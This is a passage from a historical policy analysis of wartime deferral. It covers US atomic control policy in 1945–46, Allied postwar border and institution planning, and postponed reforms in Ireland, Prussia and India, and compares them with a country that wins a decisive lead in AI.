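Stimson changed his mind twice in the summer of 1945. In June he told Truman that the United States must disclose no secrets until a system of international control was in place. At Potsdam, after dealing with the Soviets in person, he wondered whether the United States could use its monopoly on the bomb to change the Soviet state. By September he had concluded that demanding such a change would only cause resentment.

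Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, proposed a direct offer to Moscow instead. The United States would stop making and improving atomic bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would impound the bombs it had, and none of the three countries would use one unless all three consented. Stimson admitted that the Soviets might take advantage of the agreement to get the bomb a little sooner. But he cared less about whether they needed four years or twenty than about whether they would be willing partners by then. If the United States went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he expected them to grow more suspicious and work harder to build their own.

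The Cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. The discussion turned to whether to give away the secret of the bomb, which the Navy Secretary, James Forrestal, called "the property of the American people". Stimson had not proposed telling the Soviets how to make one, according to a memorandum in the State Department's records. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* says Truman told Stimson he agreed with him but never committed himself to the plan.

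Byrnes, meanwhile, had gone to a conference of foreign ministers in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviets more amenable, but it did not. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the ministers achieved little. Byrnes came home with no wish to use the bomb as a threat and little wish to negotiate about it.

The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record Byrnes's reasons for waiting on 10 October. He said that nobody yet knew enough about atomic energy or the future state of the world to discuss international cooperation, and that the powers should first see whether they could work out a decent peace. Forrestal asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". Byrnes made this option-value argument eight weeks after Japan announced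 its surrender. Victory had brought him no closer to a decision, because he could still point to something he did not know.

The British and Canadian prime ministers were due in Washington in mid-November, so on 3 November Byrnes asked Bush to write a policy. Bush proposed that countries first open their laboratories to one another, then exchange practical information under inspection, and only then renounce atomic weapons. Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves replied the next day that production of the explosive material should continue for now, and that Truman could announce a halt to bomb-making when the talks had reached a suitable point. The three governments adopted Bush's stages. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, provided that it answered on security matters to the Security Council,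 where the Soviets had a veto.

In March 1946, a board of consultants produced the boldest American plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would own or run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, so that no country could build a bomb without first seizing the authority's facilities. The plan left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present it, insisted on adding swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

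Baruch presented his plan in June 1946. Under it, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing verification afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Americans would not give up the bomb without inspection while Soviet troops threatened Europe, and the Soviets would not admit inspectors while the Americans had the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* finds that neither side showed any willingness to change its position. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, and the Soviet Union continued its own crash programme. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted at the end of December, and within weeks the plan had failed.

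### Would Stalin have accepted an earlier offer?

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the United States lost a chance at a settlement by waiting. They consider the failure of the 1946 talks "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union expected very different things from the talks and had conflicting interests around the world, and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945.

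The Soviet record supports this. In October 1946 the diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested in the plan and wanted to pursue its own policy without outside control. The American embassy in Moscow saw no sign that the Soviets would give up their "own gigantic atomic research project". The Soviets also had good reason to refuse, because the plan would have stopped their programme while the Americans still had bombs and would always have the experience of building them. In Forethought's model, the weaker side gains most from an early deal because it expects to lose. But the Soviet Union expected to catch up, and it tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

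But this evidence dates from after Hiroshima, the London conference and four months of public argument about Baruch's plan. It cannot show how Stalin would have reacted to a private approach in 1944, when both countries were fighting Germany and neither had a bomb. He would probably still have wanted one, and a police state would still have objected to foreign inspectors, so the proposal from Bohr that Roosevelt and Churchill turned down was a long shot. The risk in making it is easier to judge. Telling Stalin that the project existed would have given away very little, because he already knew about it and knew that his allies were hiding it from him.

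### Four years of restraint

The case offers one strong reason to trust a winner. For four years the United States could destroy Soviet cities and the Soviet Union could not reply in kind. American leaders knew this advantage would end, which the bargaining models treat as a reason to attack early. But they did not attack, nor did they threaten to destroy the Soviet Union unless it gave up its atomic bomb programme. They held back even during the Berlin blockade of 1948, when Soviet forces cut off land access to the western half of the city.

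This was restraint in the full sense, because other courses had been suggested. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not allow any country outside its firm alliances to have atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them. The government did not adopt this as policy. In 1948 Truman also refused to transfer the bombs from civilian to military custody.

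But the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and it had sent most of its soldiers home. A nuclear attack would have killed a great many people without stopping the Soviet army from marching into western Europe. The bomb also gave American officials less diplomatic leverage than they had hoped. In May 1945, Burr notes, Stimson wrote in his diary that Washington held a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow, but the London talks showed that he had overestimated its position.

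American restraint has at least two possible explanations, conscience and weakness, and four years is too short a period to tell them apart. A country whose AI could disarm a rival without loss would not be restrained by weakness. Its decision would also depend partly on who was in charge, since Truman turned down advice that another president might have taken.

### The three tests applied

The decision to use the bomb against Japan was still formally open after the race was won, since Truman could have refused, but the target lists, trained crews and an island base all existed before he had been president for a month. The decision on international control stayed open longer, until the American monopoly ended. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, in line with Stimson's lower estimate of four years. Houghton describes the shock to American intelligence, which had expected more time.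 The United States had never settled how to use its monopoly. Gwern expects a winner to choose the easiest stopgap until its lead is gone, and American policy after 1945 is a fair example.

Willingness depended on a handful of people, and it changed when they were replaced or changed their minds. Roosevelt's promise to Britain lapsed when he died. Byrnes first wanted to use the bomb as leverage, then wanted to avoid discussing it. Stimson, who thought about the bomb as carefully as anyone, held three positions in four months. None of them was obviously dishonest, but a promise from any of them in 1944 would have been poor evidence of American policy in 1946.

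Neither ally could make the United States share atomic secrets. American voters and legislators had more power over the government, but they used it to oppose sharing. In polls of late September 1945, some 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned were against sharing the secrets with other countries. Domestic institutions may well protect a country's own citizens from the abuse of a decisive weapon, but this case suggests that they are less likely to make a government keep its promises to foreigners.

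### How AI differs

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between the two technologies. Five of them bear on whether decisions can wait.

| | The atomic bomb in the 1940s | AI | Consequence for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments, at a few secret sites | Mostly private companies | More people would have to honour a later settlement |
| Ordinary uses | Few, and of unclear value | Many, throughout the economy | Businesses and households come to depend on a system before anyone sets its limits |
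| Danger | Plain to everyone after Hiroshima | Harder to see and more disputed | Governments may feel less pressure to agree |
| Verification | Tests are visible, and suppliers of material are few | Harder to check from outside | Later promises would be harder to enforce |
| Value of a lead | Levels off once both sides can retaliate | No obvious limit | A rival may never restore the balance |

Some differences make agreement on AI easier. Today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1945, their economic systems are less opposed, and they are not emerging from a world war. Zaidi and Dafoe also wrote in 2021 that AI research was far more open than atomic research had been, but that is less true now that the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

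The most important factor is how long the leader keeps its advantage. The failure to agree on control in 1946 was dangerous, but the United States and the Soviet Union were able to negotiate limits on their weapons from the 1960s onwards because the Soviet bomb had restored a rough balance. If an AI lead kept growing, the loser would have nothing to bargain with in later talks.

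## Allied postwar planning: borders left open, institutions agreed early

The leaders who put off deciding how to control the atomic bomb also had to plan the rest of the postwar settlement. The official US policy was to settle the borders of eastern Europe after victory, but the Allies worked out the main terms of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the United Nations while they were still fighting. The same governments made both kinds of decision in the same war, so comparing them gives some idea of how much timing mattered.

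### Why the borders had to wait

In July 1941, before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt asked Churchill to declare that Britain had made no promises about postwar territories, populations or economies. In his message, reproduced in *The Atlantic Charter (1941)*, he offered to strongly support such a statement. A month later the two leaders issued the Atlantic Charter, which drew no borders but opposed any territorial change that went against the wishes of the people concerned.

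Much of this caution came from memories of the First World War, when the Allies had secretly promised one another pieces of enemy territory. Those treaties hampered President Woodrow Wilson at the peace conference of 1919. *World War II Russian-American Relations and the Baltic States* (Padvaiskas, 1982) describes Roosevelt's Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, as determined to avoid a repeat. Hull also feared that quarrels over frontiers would distract the Allies from winning. He told reporters in November 1943 that no other policy was possible "unless someone wants to suspend the whole war", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Settlement Postponed* (1943). Millions of American voters also had family ties to the countries whose borders were in question.

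Stalin wanted the postwar borders settled at once. Between 1939 and 1941, while he had a pact with Hitler, he had annexed Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, eastern Poland and parts of Finland and Romania. When Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, visited Moscow in December 1941, German troops were still about fifty miles away, but Stalin asked him to recognise the Soviet frontiers of June 1941. In return, Stalin said, Britain could have bases in Denmark, Norway and Belgium. Eden replied that he could not commit Britain without consulting the Americans.

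Churchill at first insisted that frontiers must wait for a peace conference, but by March 1942 he was ready to recognise Stalin's. Britain feared that Stalin would make a separate peace with Germany, and it could not yet land an army in western Europe to relieve the Soviets, but it could offer him recognition of his frontiers instead.

Both sides of the argument expected Soviet demands to grow. In *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*, the American diplomat Thurston passed on a warning from the departing British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, that the demands might increase if the Allies left the matter unsettled. In *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to the Assistant Secretary of State*, Hull's deputy, Welles, thought that signing would bring new demands, very likely including eastern Poland, and called the British attitude "extraordinarily stupid". Hull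 predicted that the Soviets would press harder once their bargaining position improved. He took this as a reason to concede nothing, although in the bargaining models such an expected power shift is a reason to get terms early.

For a while his policy worked. In May 1942 the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, came to London to sign a treaty recognising the annexation of the Baltic states, and Hull threatened to denounce it publicly. Eden offered an alliance that did not mention borders, and Stalin accepted. Padvaiskas credits both Hull's threat and Roosevelt's hints that Allied troops would soon land in western Europe. Molotov went on to Washington. According to ibiblio's *Conversations Between the President and Mr. Molotov*, the two governments announced a "full understanding" there about the task of creating a second front in 1942, but the Allies did not land in Normandy until June 1944.

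### A concession in private

By March 1943 the Soviets had won at Stalingrad, and Roosevelt no longer thought anyone could force them out of the Baltic states. He suggested to Eden that Britain and America might trade recognition of Soviet control there for something else.

At the Tehran conference on 1 December 1943, Roosevelt asked to see Stalin without Churchill. *Bohlen Minutes*, the American interpreter's record, reports that Roosevelt said he would like to see Poland's eastern border moved west and its western border moved as far as the River Oder. He said he could not publicly take part in such a decision because he might have to run for re-election in 1944 and did not want to lose the votes of six or seven million Polish Americans. He joked that he did not intend to go to war over the Baltic states, and asked only for a public statement about future elections there. Stalin replied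 that the people would have plenty of chances to express their will under the Soviet constitution, and refused any international control.

About two weeks earlier, Hull had told reporters that territorial disputes must wait. The public policy of deferral therefore hid a decision that Roosevelt had already made. Padvaiskas complains that Roosevelt got nothing in return except the hope of Stalin's goodwill. Fear of the voters had been one of the original reasons for waiting, and it had now become a reason to keep the decision secret.

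The Allies also had little left to learn by waiting. A memorandum from the American embassy in Moscow, dated two weeks after the conference and included in the U.S. State Department's *Tehran Conference (EUREKA)* (1943), already reported that Moscow wanted to break up Germany, opposed federations of smaller states, and preferred that the three victors hold bases in Europe. If the main uncertainty was what Stalin wanted, postponing decisions had little option value.

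### Percentages and armies

Churchill tried to preserve some British influence by bargaining with Stalin himself. In Moscow on 9 October 1944, he wrote down a list of countries and the share of influence each side should have in them, and Stalin ticked it. Neither man defined what 75 percent of the influence in a country would mean. Over the next two days, their foreign ministers raised the Soviet share in Hungary and Bulgaria to 80 percent. Roosevelt was not a party to the deal, which did not cover Poland.

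| Country | Soviet share in Churchill's note | Main forces there when the war in Europe ended | Government at the end of 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | Soviet | Communist |
| Bulgaria | 75% | Soviet | Communist |
| Hungary | 50% | Soviet | Communist |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | Yugoslav communist | Communist, but expelled from the Soviet bloc |
| Greece | 10% | British and Greek | Anti-communist, fighting a civil war |

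Which army occupied each country predicts its postwar government better than the percentages do. In Hungary, where Churchill had proposed an even split, the Communists won only 17 percent of the vote in the free election of November 1945, but with Soviet troops in the country, they had taken control by 1948. Padvaiskas quotes Stalin telling Yugoslav communists in April 1945, "Everyone imposes his own system as far as his army can reach."

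There were exceptions. The Soviets occupied eastern Austria for ten years without installing a communist government, and they left Czechoslovakia in 1945, more than two years before the Communists seized power there. The percentages may also have had some effect in Greece. When British troops fought the communist-led resistance in Athens in December 1944, Stalin did not intervene, though he may simply have thought Greece was not worth a quarrel.

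By the time the three leaders met at Yalta in February 1945, the Red Army held most of Poland. Stalin had installed a government there, while Britain and America recognised the Polish government in exile in London. The FDR Library's *FDR at Yalta* describes how the leaders "papered over" this disagreement. Stalin agreed to reorganise the Polish government he had installed and to hold "free and unfettered elections" as soon as possible, but the declaration set no date and provided for no inspectors. The Polish Communists rigged the election held in January 1947.

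The peace conference to settle the frontiers never took place in the form its supporters expected. In *Yalta 1945*, Harbutt contrasts the year of negotiation at Vienna after Napoleon's defeat, and the months at Paris in 1919, with the often hurried meetings between 1941 and 1946. The victors signed treaties with Germany's smaller allies in 1947. But at Potsdam in 1945 they had left the final decision on Poland's western border to a German peace settlement, and Poland expelled the Germans living in the affected territory and resettled it. By the time a united Germany confirmed the border by treaty in 1990, Poles had been living there for 45 years. The question had formally stayed open until then, but the expulsions and resettlement had locked in the border almost from the start.

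### Would an earlier deal have been better?

Many historians doubt that an earlier agreement would have made much difference. In a conversation with fellow historian Rees, David Reynolds argues that Roosevelt could not have given Poland to Stalin, because "Stalin had already got it". Roosevelt could have used economic aid to press Stalin harder, but Reynolds expects that this would have caused more ill feeling without saving the Poles. Max Hastings, quoted in *FDR and the reshaping of Europe*, says that if the Allies were serious about freeing eastern Europe, they would have had to invade France in 1943. On this view, Britain and America decided eastern Europe's future when they chose where and when to fight.

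Others blame Roosevelt's diplomacy. The FDR Library's collection includes John T. Flynn's charge that Roosevelt surrendered the rights of small nations to Stalin in the hope of softening him. Wilson Miscamble argues more moderately that Roosevelt should have been more guarded with Stalin from the beginning and listened to advisers who knew the Soviet Union. S. M. Plokhy disputes the claim that a sick Roosevelt gave way on impulse at Yalta, because his positions there closely matched those he had taken at Tehran. Any criticism of those positions must therefore also apply to Tehran in 1943.

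Poland may have been offered better terms earlier in the war than it got in 1945. In March 1942 its exiled prime minister, General Sikorski, told Welles that Stalin had pressed him to sign a secret treaty. According to the U.S. State Department's record of the conversation, Poland would have gained East Prussia, accepted only a slight change to its eastern border and recognised the Soviet Union's right to the Baltic states. Sikorski refused to sign any such treaty until the war was won. In 1945 Poland lost nearly half its prewar territory to the Soviet Union, although it received a large part of eastern Germany in compensation.

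Settling the borders early would not have stopped Stalin from asking for more once his army was in Warsaw, so leaving them open may have been a less serious mistake than it looks. A border treaty would not have protected Poland from a communist government either, and it would have harmed the Baltic peoples, who had no part in the talks.

Refusing to sign did help the Baltic states. Whatever Roosevelt said at Tehran, the United States never formally recognised their annexation, so when they regained independence in 1991 they could claim that they had never lawfully lost it. The treaty that Britain nearly signed in 1942 would have weakened that claim. An early agreement that only ratified what the stronger side had seized would have been worse than none.

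The Allies did agree in advance on the zones each would occupy in Germany, and the agreement held. Their representatives drew the boundaries in September 1944. When Germany surrendered the following May, American troops had advanced deep into the Soviet zone. Churchill wanted to keep them there to bargain with, but Truman withdrew them at the beginning of July. At the same time, American and British forces moved into their sectors of Berlin, which the Red Army had captured alone. So an advance agreement could determine who held territory, regardless of where the armies stood, when each side held something the other was due to receive. Poland had no comparable protection, because the Western Allies held no territory that Stalin was waiting for.

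### Institutions designed during the war

In July 1944, less than a month after the landings in Normandy, delegates from 44 countries met in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to agree on a monetary system. Britain's John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury had spent about two years on rival plans. Keynes wanted a generous lender that would also put pressure on countries with large trade surpluses. White wanted a smaller fund that would limit how much the United States might have to lend. White mostly got his way, because Britain relied on American supplies and would need American money after the war. The IMF would begin with $8.8 billion, including $2.75 billion from the United States, and votes would roughly follow contributions.

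The delegates could not foresee every economic crisis, so they agreed on who would decide. Each member would fix the value of its currency and could change it only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term they left undefined. If a country wanted to move more than 10 percent from its original rate, the IMF would judge whether the change met that test. Hart's theory of incomplete contracts suggests this approach of assigning decision rights while leaving the decisions themselves open.

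Agreement on the United Nations took longer. Between August and October 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted a plan at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. They proposed an assembly of all members and a Security Council with permanent seats for the great powers, but could not agree on what each power should be able to veto. The American, British and Soviet leaders returned to this at Yalta in February 1945. Minutes reproduced in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* show them discussing the world organisation and Poland in a single session on 6 February. Stalin accepted an American formula for the veto and got two extra Soviet votes in the assembly.

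Fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, seven weeks after Germany surrendered and seven weeks before Japan announced its surrender. Smaller countries disliked the veto but had to choose between that charter and none. Poland had no delegation because the Allies still had not agreed on who governed it.

The Allies could reach these agreements because they needed one another. The United States wanted Soviet help against Japan, the Soviet Union wanted American supplies, and Britain wanted both American money and an American commitment to Europe. Hull also used the war to build support at home. In November 1943 he disclosed that he had been consulting leaders of all parties for more than a year, according to Papers Past's *The Moscow Conference*. That month the Senate voted 85 to 5 in favour of joining an international organisation to keep the peace.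 In July 1945, while American soldiers were still preparing to invade Japan, the Senate approved the UN charter by 89 to 2 on the 28th, and Truman signed the law accepting the Bretton Woods agreements on the 31st.

### Wilson's attempt to settle it afterwards

Wilson had taken the opposite approach in the First World War. In July 1917 he wrote to his adviser Edward House that Britain and France did not share his views on the peace, but that after the war America could "force them to our way of thinking", partly because they would then depend on it financially. He called publicly for a league of nations in January 1918, but he did not negotiate its terms with the Allies while they were desperate for American soldiers.

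After the armistice that November, the Allies needed Wilson less. Roberts (2001) points out in *Pushing Restraint* that demobilisation dissolved American military power almost overnight, when treaty discussions had hardly begun. Britain and France still owed the United States enormous sums, but the debt gave Wilson less control than he had expected. He got his League at the Paris conference, though he made concessions on other matters partly to secure it.

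Woodrow Wilson failed to win enough support at home for the League of Nations. His party had lost control of Congress in elections six days before the armistice, and he took no leading Republican to the peace conference in Paris. The Treaty of Versailles won a majority of 49 to 35 in its final Senate vote in March 1920, but that was seven votes short of the two thirds it needed, and the United States never joined the League.

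Delay does not explain all of this. Wilson told his supporters to reject a version of the treaty with reservations, which might have passed. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that an agreement was within reach in 1919 and blames its failure on Wilson's stubborn convictions, the poor use of American power and missed opportunities. Roosevelt's officials also had the advantage of knowing how Wilson had failed. Still, a wartime vote would have given opponents less time to organise, and senators who opposed the president's peace plan would have had to reject it during the fighting.

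### Why a winner might bind itself

Ikenberry's general theory is the most developed argument that winners can be trusted to make good decisions after victory. A state that wins a great war suddenly gains power over others. It can dominate them, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or build an order they will accept.

To dominate other states, the winner has to threaten or pay them in one dispute after another, and its lead may not last. If it accepts rules that limit its power, weaker states have less reason to resist. The winner gives up some immediate gains in return for willing cooperation, under rules that may still serve it after its power declines. The weaker states get some protection against both domination and abandonment. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, which makes losing an election bearable because the winners cannot use their victory to stay in power forever.

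Ikenberry also argues that a larger gap in power makes the bargain easier, since the winner has more to offer and the others have more to fear. The bargaining models predict the opposite, because a weaker side cannot rely on a promise it cannot enforce. Ikenberry answers that institutions among democracies are hard to leave. Foreign governments can see how a democracy makes decisions and lobby those who make them, and ties between the countries multiply over time.

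Some of the record supports him. The United States formed the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance that commits it to defend western Europe, in 1949 and signed its security treaty with Japan in 1951. Both came after victory, so waiting did not prevent either. But by then the United States had a new rival and needed allies and bases against it. Ikenberry acknowledges that the Cold War makes his theory hard to test, and he relies partly on how well these institutions lasted after the Soviet Union collapsed.

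Ikenberry's critics doubt that it was the institutions that restrained the leading state. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, is sceptical that they effectively limit a dominant state. Roberts observes that they sometimes do and sometimes don't, and asks what makes the difference. Ikenberry returned to the question in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), where he considers the Iraq War and what he calls the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. In both cases the leading state acted against the restraint he recommends.

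The theory also gives much less reason to expect restraint from dictatorships. Ikenberry finds that the undemocratic states of 1815 could not make binding commitments, and Stalin, another winner in 1945, chose domination. Even a democratic winner has reason to make concessions to win other countries' consent only if it needs their cooperation or expects its lead to shrink. A country with a decisive strategic advantage in AI might not need their cooperation or expect its lead to shrink.

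### Could the order of events have made the difference?

Money and voting rules are easier to agree on than land. Most countries gain from stable currencies, but one country can gain a province only if another loses it. Reynolds adds that Roosevelt and Hull cared far more about bringing the great powers into one organisation than about Europe's borders, so they put more effort into institutions. Stalin also gave up little by joining the United Nations. According to the FDR Library, he thought that security depended on deals among the great powers, and the veto protected him from any deals he had not agreed to.

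Signing early was not enough to hold even the institutions together. Soviet delegates signed the final document at Bretton Woods, but their government let the December 1945 deadline for joining pass. It joined the United Nations, where it had a veto, but stayed out of the IMF and World Bank, where the United States would have the most votes. The early agreements lasted where members continued to benefit from them. Agreeing early secured American membership while public support was high, and other countries' consent while they still needed American help.

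The decision to leave borders open failed the first of the three tests before the war was over. The fighting moved armies into the disputed land and set off expulsions, so each month of delay left less to decide. The institutions did better because their founders had left many specific questions open and set up bodies to answer them.

The winners varied in their willingness to keep wartime agreements. Truman honoured the agreed zones in Germany although he had the troops in place to ignore them. Stalin had promised elections in Poland but had little reason to hold them, since he wanted a loyal government there and expected free voters to reject one.

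The agreements were hardest to enforce against the most powerful countries. Britain and America could protest about Poland or withhold aid and recognition, but were not prepared to fight the Red Army. The historian Thomas Bailey, also quoted by the FDR Library, thinks Stalin's written pledge was still useful because breaking it exposed his duplicity. That may have helped unite the West, but Poland did not hold a free parliamentary election until 1991. Other countries were also unable to hold the United States to its central promise under the Bretton Woods system, to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The United States kept that promise for as long as it could afford to, then President Nixon ended it in August 1971 without consulting them.

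## Domestic reforms promised for after the war

Nixon could drop the gold promise because no foreign government could stop him. Governments at war also make promises to their own people, who can vote, strike, refuse to enlist or rebel. That pressure might be enough to make a government carry out the reforms it has postponed.

In Ireland, Prussia, India and Republican Spain, political leaders put off a major reform until a war was over. By contrast, the US Congress approved the abolition of slavery during the Civil War, and Britain widened the right to vote nine months before the armistice of 1918. These cases are well known, some of them because they ended badly. They can show how delay changes a promise, but estimating how often promises fail would take a larger sample.

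### Ireland: a law passed and suspended

Irish nationalists had campaigned since the 1870s for home rule, meaning a parliament in Dublin with limited powers. According to Dáil 100's *The 1918 General Election*, their party held the balance of power in the House of Commons after winning 73 seats in December 1910, and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, agreed to home rule in exchange for its support. Protestant unionists in the northern province of Ulster formed a private army to resist home rule, and nationalists formed another. 1914-1918-online's *Irish Home Rule* (2016) reports that the two forces had nearly 250,000 members on paper by the summer of 1914.

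When Britain entered the First World War that August, all parties wanted to postpone the quarrel but disagreed about how. In the parliamentary debate of 15 September (Hansard, 1914), the Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, who supported the unionists, proposed leaving the bill where it stood until the war ended. He offered to delay the next election so that the nationalists would not lose by it. Asquith objected that this would put years of work "at the mercy of a chapter of accidents". Three days later home rule became law alongside the *Suspensory Act, 1914*, which delayed its operation for twelve months or, if the war lasted longer, until a date no later than the war's end.

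This left open the hardest question, what to do about Ulster. Asquith promised another bill on Ulster before home rule took effect, and called the use of force there "absolutely unthinkable". Bonar Law replied that Asquith had already broken one pledge on the subject, asked whether the new one was any stronger, and led his party out of the chamber. The nationalist leader, John Redmond, accepted the delay and saw value in keeping the question open. He wanted a parliament for the whole of Ireland but did not want any county forced to join. He admitted that these aims were incompatible for the moment, but hoped that Catholics and Protestants who fought side by side would come to terms.

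Redmond lost most of his leverage within a year. In May 1915 Asquith brought Bonar Law and the Ulster leader, Edward Carson, into a coalition government, which no longer needed Irish votes. At Easter 1916 republicans seized the centre of Dublin, and after they surrendered, the army shot 15 people for their part in the rising. According to Dáil 100, the long suspension of home rule had helped create the conditions for the rising. That summer David Lloyd George tried to bring in home rule at once without six Ulster counties. He let Redmond believe the exclusion would be temporary but assured Carson in writing that it would not, and the deal collapsed.

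The historian Joseph Connell recounts that a convention of 101 delegates began looking for a settlement in July 1917. By the time it finished in April 1918, the government was preparing to conscript Irishmen. Stephen Gwynn, a nationalist MP who had worked on the convention's report for nearly a year, regretted that it was now little more than "waste paper", according to The Irish Times' *The day the Home Rule movement died*. In the election that December, Sinn Féin, which wanted a republic, won 73 Irish seats and Redmond's old party won six.

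Even then Britain did not formally have to keep the promise, because it had not declared the war legally over. In September 1920 The Gazette (1920), the government's official journal, printed an order made under the 1914 suspension. Three months later Parliament replaced the suspended law with one that divided Ireland in two. Home rule only ever took effect in the six northern counties, where unionists had armed themselves to prevent it. Nationalists elsewhere fought a guerrilla war, and in 1922 their part of the country became the Irish Free State, with far more independence than Redmond had asked for.

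The delay was not the only reason home rule failed. According to William Murphy in *The Context*, close observers may have suspected in early 1914 that home rule was "already fatally ill", and enforcing it in Ulster that year could have started a civil war. But the same Act of 1914 also suspended the reform ending the Church of England's official status in Wales, and that reform took effect in March 1920 after the parties had compromised over money. Wales had no private armies, and Parliament had already settled the main terms. A postponed promise can evidently survive if its main terms are settled and nobody is both willing and able to overturn it.

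### Prussia: a promise that its opponents had to carry out

Prussia, which had about three fifths of Germany's people, divided its voters into three classes by how much tax they paid, and each class chose a third of the electors. In 1908 a single taxpayer made up the entire first class in 2,214 districts, according to *Der Kampf um die preußische Wahlreform im Ersten Weltkrieg* (Patemann, 1964), a history of the struggle over this system. In the 1913 election the Social Democrats won 28 percent of the vote but only 10 of 443 seats.

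The Social Democrats nevertheless backed the war in 1914. According to 1914-1918-online's *Governments, Parliaments and Parties (Germany)*, many of their reformers thought the government could no longer refuse them equal votes once they had proved their patriotism. By March 1917, after a winter of severe hunger, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was making the same argument. In a speech printed in *Bethmann Hollweg on Constitutional Reform* (1917), he said that rich and poor had given their best in the war, and that nobody could claim to have done more than anyone else.

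That April, Kaiser Wilhelm II (1917) declared in *Wilhelm II's "Easter Message"* that Prussia no longer had room for the three-class system, but he put off the change "until our warriors have returned home". His reason was fair, since soldiers at the front could not help redesign the constitution. But he promised only direct and secret voting and did not say that all votes would count equally. Within days, the Wanganui Herald's *Kaiser's Reforms* (1917) carried a report that official interpreters were already weakening the programme.

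In July, with his government in crisis, the Kaiser ordered a bill for equal suffrage in time for the next election, the Feilding Star's *Political* (1917) reported. By then Bethmann Hollweg had angered the conservatives without satisfying the reformers, and he lost office within days. The bill still had to pass the lower house, where the conservatives owed their strength to the voting system it would abolish. In May 1918, when Germany still hoped to win in France, the house passed the bill by 236 votes to 185 with equal suffrage struck out, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Equal Suffrage in Prussia* (1918).

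The conservatives gave way only when the army was losing. On 24 October the upper house accepted equal suffrage with no votes against. The constitution required a second vote at least 21 days later, so the house set one for 15 November. Patemann calculates that the reform could have become law by 9 December. But the Kaiser fell on 9 November, and on the day set for the second vote a revolutionary government dissolved the lower house and abolished the upper one. It had already announced equal suffrage for women as well as men.

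Theodor Heuss, later West Germany's first president, wrote that October that Foch, the Allied commander, had defeated Heydebrand, the leader of the Prussian conservatives. Patemann recalls that the conservatives had often been warned that equal suffrage was coming anyway, and that they might still obtain safeguards in return if they granted it in good time. They ignored the warning and lost everything they might have bargained for. In Forethought's model, too, a leader has reason to settle while it is still ahead.

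### India: a promise kept by a weaker Britain

In August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the British minister responsible for India, announced that Britain would gradually develop self-governing institutions there, leading to responsible government within the empire. He set no date, and Britain would decide the pace. More than a million Indians served overseas during the war.

After the war, Britain gave Indians a small share of power. A 1919 law put elected ministers in the provinces in charge of matters such as schools and public health, while British governors and their officials kept control of the police and finance. This fulfilled Britain's promise as worded, but the promise was so vague that it was easy to keep. In the same year, the colonial government extended its wartime powers to detain people without trial, and troops in Amritsar fired on an unarmed crowd, killing at least 379 people by the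 official count. By 1930 the main nationalist party, the Indian National Congress, was demanding complete independence.

Britain made larger promises in the Second World War, as its position worsened. In August 1940, after France had fallen, it recognised Indians' right to frame their own constitution after the war. It also promised minorities that it would impose no arrangement without their consent. Congress rejected the offer. In March 1942, after Japan had captured Singapore and Rangoon, Britain sent Stafford Cripps with a better one. An elected assembly would write a constitution as soon as the fighting ended, India would be free to leave the Commonwealth, and any province could stay out of the new state. Until then, Britain would keep control of defence. Congress wanted a real share of power at once, and the talks failed. Critics mocked the offer as a post-dated cheque on a failing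 bank, because they doubted both that Britain would want to keep its promise and that it would survive to do so.

That August, Congress demanded that the British leave immediately. The authorities arrested more than 100,000 people and kept the party's main leaders in prison for most of the rest of the war. The Muslim League used the time to organise. In 1937 it had won less than a quarter of the provincial seats reserved for Muslims. By the elections of 1945–46 it wanted a separate country, and it won more than four fifths of those seats.

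Britain kept its promise in August 1947, two years after Japan's surrender. Some of the credit belongs to the Labour government elected in 1945, which believed in Indian independence. It replaced Churchill, who had led the opposition to Indian self-government in the 1930s. But Britain was also nearly bankrupt and owed India more than £1 billion for wartime supplies. Sailors of the Royal Indian Navy had mutinied in 1946, and few people in London thought Britain could hold India by force for much longer.

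This case supports deferral better than the others, because Britain carried out the main part of what it had offered. But the claimants could also have made refusal very damaging to Britain. Montagu's promise brought much less, and it fell due when Britain had just won a war and its empire was larger than ever. An AI winner with a decisive strategic advantage would be in a stronger position than Britain was on either occasion.

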